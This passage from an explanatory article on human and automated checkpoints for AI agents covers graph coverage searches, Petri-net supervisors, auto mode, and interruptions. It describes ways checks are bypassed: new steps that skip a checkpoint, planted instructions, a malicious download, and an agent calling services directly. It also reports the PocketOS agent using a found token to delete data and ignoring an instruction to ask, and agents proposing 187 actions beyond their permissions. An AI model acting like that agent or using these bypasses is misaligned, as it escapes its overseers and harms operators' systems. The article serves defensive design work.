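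| No declared graph | Coverage only by checkpoints directly before consequential actions | Every earlier position for a checkpoint, except a review of every tool call |

The last row follows from the definition of a dominator. If any tool call can follow any other, the graph has an arrow between every pair of tools, so the only steps on every route to a payment are the start, the model's choice of the next call, and the payment itself. A checkpoint at the start comes before anyone knows what the agent will do, and one at the model's choice would interrupt every tool call.

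Nobody will read a new graph for every request, so software has to search each generated graph for actions that no checkpoint covers. The developer has to decide what happens when the search finds one. The software can add a checkpoint before each uncovered action, or ask the model for another graph, up to a set number of tries. The developer can place any spare automated verifiers using Sherlock's placement rule, which requires only the graph's shape.

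The mildest change is to use only part of a larger fixed graph. Deleting steps along with their arrows can't create a new route, so the smaller graph keeps the larger one's checkpoint coverage. But skipping a step by connecting the steps on either side of it can create an unguarded route if the skipped step is a checkpoint.

### Checking the graph again after every change

Suppose the maintenance agent's database change has failed three times, and the agent adds a step that restores a table from a backup and writes it to the live database. This version of the workflow has only one checkpoint, just before the call to the sub-workflow, and the new step bypasses it. If the software repeats the coverage search before allowing the new step, it finds the route with no checkpoint and can reject the step or add a checkpoint.

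When the agent adds or changes a step, the program has to search from that step as well as from the start, because the run may already be past a checkpoint. If it finds a route from that step to a consequential action that doesn't pass a checkpoint, the run needs another review. For example, suppose a reviewer has approved a fix, and the agent then adds a step that edits the release settings before publishing. Every route from the start still passes the checkpoint, but in this run the new step comes after the review.

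Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a related control for applications in which a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, can change the graph. A separate program with no language model compares each proposed change with a specification written in advance. In their example, the orchestrator may run up to three copies of a research agent at once, and a research agent may gain a tool for fetching web pages only if it gives a reason and a person approves. The orchestrator can't change the specification or switch off the checks.

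The coverage search is still necessary when there is a list of permitted changes. For example, a specification might allow the orchestrator to reroute work between existing steps, and a new route could bypass a checkpoint. The list and the search also miss changes that don't alter the arrows, such as giving an existing step a more powerful credential. The software should treat a new tool or credential as a change to the graph.

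Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it on three scenarios. In 75 runs, they showed every agent the full list of tools but left each agent's permissions unchanged. The agents proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and none were carried out. This result concerns permissions more than changing graphs, since the scenarios averaged at most one graph change per run. The researchers present the counts as a description of the prototype, not a security evaluation.

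The prototype also shows why old runs are a poor guide to new ones. In two of the scenarios, all 25 runs followed different sequences of events, and in the third, 22 of 25 did. A developer's estimate of review load from a few runs could be very inaccurate.

### Attaching checkpoints to kinds of action

A developer can make a checkpoint independent of the graph by attaching it to a kind of action, such as any payment or deletion. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, the specification names a tool, and the software pauses for approval whenever an agent calls that tool, whatever path led to the call. Attaching checkpoints to actions works in all four cases, including an agent with no declared graph.

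Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used check of this type that uses a model as the reviewer. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) explains that requiring a person to approve every command creates a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

Developers could keep the number of human reviews small by reserving them for irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and classified 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing each of these would mean about 8 reviews per 1,000 tool calls. The share is a rough guide, because a model made the classifications and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

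The checkpoint still has to recognize the action. Shi and DiFranzo note that a system can have a checkpoint for deleting files but none for sending messages. A tool that runs arbitrary commands can do both, so a check in the service that carries out the action is more reliable than a rule based on tool names.

A command that looks routine can also do harm. Anthropic reports that in tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant malicious instructions succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The programmer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In that attack, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests, but the program that downloads them steals data.

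### Harm in a sequence of ordinary actions

A checkpoint that judges each action correctly on its own can still miss harm that depends on the order of the actions. Suppose the maintenance agent reads a customer's record to reproduce a bug, then posts a comment about the bug on a public issue tracker. Both actions are part of its job, but the comment may contain the customer's address, which could not leak if the agent posted the comment before reading the record.

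Luo and Leon-Garcia make the same point about a database read followed by an external message. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can't include such cases, because the company could examine only single tool calls from its customers' agents, not how they combined.

If a developer put a checkpoint on every public comment, most of the reviews would be unnecessary. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 runs post one comment each, and only 20 of those 200 read a customer record first. Checking only the runs that read a customer record before commenting would take 20 reviews instead of 200.

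### Keeping a record of what has happened

To apply such a rule, the software keeps a log of each run. Once the agent has read a customer record, the software holds any later public comment for review. The software can enforce required steps the same way, by blocking publishing unless the log contains both a passed test and an approval. Agentproof's temporal rules can track events in a live run this way.

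The record works without a declared graph because it depends only on events. However, it has to cover every event that matters, including those in sub-workflows and in other runs that share the agent's memory. It can also become too strict: if the agent looked at a customer record early in a day-long run, every later comment would go to a reviewer. Letting the note expire would reduce the reviews, but an attacker could wait for it to expire, just as they can wait for a fading risk score to drop.

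A yes-or-no record of approval isn't enough, as with the sub-workflow that skipped its second review. The record has to count approvals and subtract one each time the agent uses one.

### Petri nets

A Petri net is a diagram for this kind of counting. It has places, usually drawn as circles, which hold marks. It also has transitions, drawn as bars, which remove marks from some places and add marks to others. A transition can happen only if every place it removes marks from holds enough of them. The state of the system is the number of marks currently in each place.

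Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, use a Petri net to control an agent's tool calls. When a person approves a release, a mark appears in a place called "approved". Starting the release removes it. At any moment,

unspent approvals = initial approvals + approvals granted − releases started.

With no initial approvals, the agent can never start more releases than people have approved, because the number of marks can't fall below zero. This holds for any number of approvals and any order of events, whereas a method with a fixed list of states can only count up to a limit chosen in advance. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved file, as ZeroGate's passes do.

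The agent doesn't have to follow a planned route through the net. It proposes whatever tool call it likes, and the controller carries out the call only if it passes four checks:

- The call corresponds to a transition in the net.
- A separate validator accepts its arguments, such as the recipient of a message.
- The necessary marks are present.
- The supervisor, a table calculated in advance, permits the transition in the current state.

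If a check fails, the agent receives an error and can try something else. A deployment without an approval fails the third check, however persuasive a hidden instruction is. But an action that passes all four checks goes ahead even if the agent's purpose is malicious. If a person approves a file with a hidden flaw, the controller will let the agent release it.

The controller blocks any kind of action that the developer didn't include as a transition in its net. Adding a new kind of action would require a new net and a new supervisor. Calculating the supervisor can also be slow, because the number of possible states can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

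### Looking ahead to events nobody can refuse

The supervisor has to account for events that the controller can't block, such as tool results, human decisions and outside incidents. The calculation starts with all the states that the developer hasn't forbidden. It removes every state from which an unblockable event could lead to a forbidden or removed state, and every state from which the run could no longer finish. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The supervisor then permits exactly the actions that lead to a remaining state.

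In Gu and Zhu's main example, a release must not go live while an incident has frozen all releases. In their first design, each rollout finishes by itself once started, so if an incident occurs after the start, the release goes live during the freeze. They calculate that no safe supervisor can permit any deployment under this design. Splitting the rollout into a preparation step and a publishing step solves the problem, because the supervisor can block publishing until the freeze ends.

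The example also matters for human checkpoints, because an approval before a slow action is based only on what the reviewer knew when the action started. If conditions can change during the action and make its result harmful, the workflow needs another point where it can stop before the result takes effect.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Gu and Zhu prove that the running system never reaches an unsafe state if the supervisor is safe in the net and four assumptions hold. The table gives an example of how each assumption can fail.

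| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The net starts in a state that matches reality | The net begins with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each real step changes the net correctly | The software treats deleting the live database as deleting the test database |
| The forbidden states include every unsafe situation | The developer forgot to forbid leaking a password |
| No consequential action or outside event bypasses the controller | The agent calls the deployment service from a command line, or nobody reports an incident |

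The proof goes through the run step by step, showing that the net still matches reality after each one. It relies heavily on its assumptions, any of which can fail in ordinary software. Gu and Zhu expect most errors in the component that translates the agent's proposals into transitions. The last assumption would have failed in the PocketOS deletion, where the agent found a token that let it act directly.

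### What "least intrusive" means

A supervisor that refuses as little as possible at each moment may still refuse more often than necessary over the whole run. Suppose an agent can finish a task directly or open a settings page first, and it chooses the page half the time. Opening the page is safe, but 90% of the agent's proposals there are for a forbidden change, and the rest are for finishing the task. If the supervisor allows the page, it refuses an average of 9 proposals per visit, or 4.5 per run. If it blocks the page, it refuses an average of 1 per run.

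Gu and Zhu call a safe supervisor least intrusive if it has the lowest expected cost, measured in refusals or in calls to the model. When only refusals count, *J*(*M*) is the lowest expected number of further refusals from state *M*. They prove in their second theorem that the supervisor should allow a safe action leading to state *M*′ only if *J*(*M*′) ≤ *J*(*M*) + 1. In the example, *J* is 1 at the start and 9 on the settings page, so the supervisor blocks the action leading to that page because 9 is greater than 2.

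To calculate *J*, the developer has to estimate how often the agent will propose each action. A bad estimate can make the agent much slower. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, a wrong estimate raises the expected number of model calls from 2 to 100. The supervisor stays safe even with a bad estimate, because the rule only adds refusals to a supervisor that is already safe.

The theorem also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next. With real models it often does, and the small models in Gumaan's experiments became more likely to repeat a failed call. More importantly for oversight, the measure doesn't count human decisions, so a least intrusive supervisor saves the agent's effort but doesn't necessarily reduce the number of reviews.

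### Tests of the Petri-net controller

Gu and Zhu simulated a release agent with a script in place of a language model. The script usually proposed the correct next step, but sometimes it proposed a legitimate step too early. In up to half of its proposals, depending on the setting, a planted instruction made it try to deploy immediately. Gu and Zhu ran 10,000 simulations at each setting.

With the controller, no unauthorized deployment occurred and every run finished its task, but the controller refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per run. A simulated classifier that checked only for planted instructions let through unauthorized deployments in about 15% of runs even when there were no such instructions, because it didn't block deployments that the script mistakenly proposed too early.

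The zero was guaranteed, because the controller blocks any deployment without an approval mark. The script also simulated the reviewer, who always approved, and never simulated an incident, so the test didn't use the supervisor's ability to look ahead. The test shows what the rules do when the net matches reality, but not how often a real agent would get around them or give up after a refusal.

The researchers tested the least intrusive rule in a separate calculation. The release agent can run its tests and its security scan in either order, and they assumed that it tends to request deployment too early once the tests have passed. If these premature requests make up more than 43/60 (about 72%) of its proposals at that point, the rule makes the agent run the scan first. When they make up 90%, running the scan first reduces the extra refusals from 4.4 to 1.2 per run.

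### Reviews requested by the agent

An agent can also stop and ask for help without needing a graph or a list of dangerous actions. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic concludes that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

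In 35% of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it was collecting diagnostic information or test results. In only 11% did it ask for approval or confirmation before an action. Claude itself classified the reasons.

Oversight can't depend only on the agent asking for approval, because the mistake that makes an action harmful can also keep the agent from asking. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test database has no reason to ask. An attacker who controls the agent through a planted instruction can also tell it not to ask. The PocketOS agent apparently disregarded an instruction to ask.

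Suppose 20 of every 1,000 fixes are harmful, and the agent requests review of 10 of those and 50 harmless ones. A reviewer who misses 20% of the harmful fixes they review stops 8, and 12 go public. With a checkpoint before every publication, the same reviewer stops 16, and 4 go public.

The requests do use the reviewer's time better than the fixed checkpoint, with one harmful fix stopped per 7.5 reviews rather than one per 62.5. So they are useful for reversible work that would otherwise get no review. Before a consequential action, they can supplement a fixed checkpoint but not replace it.

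### Interruptions by the user

Users can interrupt an agent even when it doesn't ask for approval. In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The share of sessions in which users approved all actions automatically also rose with experience, from about 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets both increases as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

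The data fit that interpretation but don't show that watching prevents harm. Users who approve everything in advance give the agent more chances to do something they need to interrupt. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five listed reasons was to stop a dangerous action.

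Interrupting also works only if the user is watching and reacts in time. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January, and few people will watch closely for that long. The PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. An interruption can stop a slow mistake, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it can't replace a checkpoint before a fast, irreversible action.

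The figures come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic published the test with planted dangerous commands more recently, in August, but it measured answers to permission requests. It doesn't show how well people choose when to interrupt or how well Claude chooses when to ask.

### Reviews started by a coordinator

Luo and Leon-Garcia propose also letting the orchestrator start a review, because it can see the whole run. It would call a person when costs accumulate or the agents behave unusually, even if no single action requires approval. Individual agents would also send their requests to the orchestrator, which would decide whether to pass them on.

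That last arrangement adds a second point of failure. If an agent requests help in 80% of the cases where it should, and the orchestrator passes on 80% of those requests, a person sees only 64% of the cases. The orchestrator may also be a language model and make the same mistake as the agent. It would be safer to send requests about consequential actions directly to a person and let the orchestrator filter only the rest.

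This is a proposal, and the prototype doesn't test whether an orchestrator would choose the right moments. A script approved every review so the runs could finish unattended. The researchers note that these runs show how the software pauses and records a decision, but not how people would judge the requests or how long that would take.

Claude Code has a simpler version based on fixed counts. According to Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode to Prevent Mass File Deletions*, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks the same action three times in a row or blocks 20 actions in a session. A fixed count doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the whole run, but it reflects only the actions that the classifier blocks. If an agent read a customer record and then posted a comment, neither action would add to the count if the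 classifier classified both as harmless.
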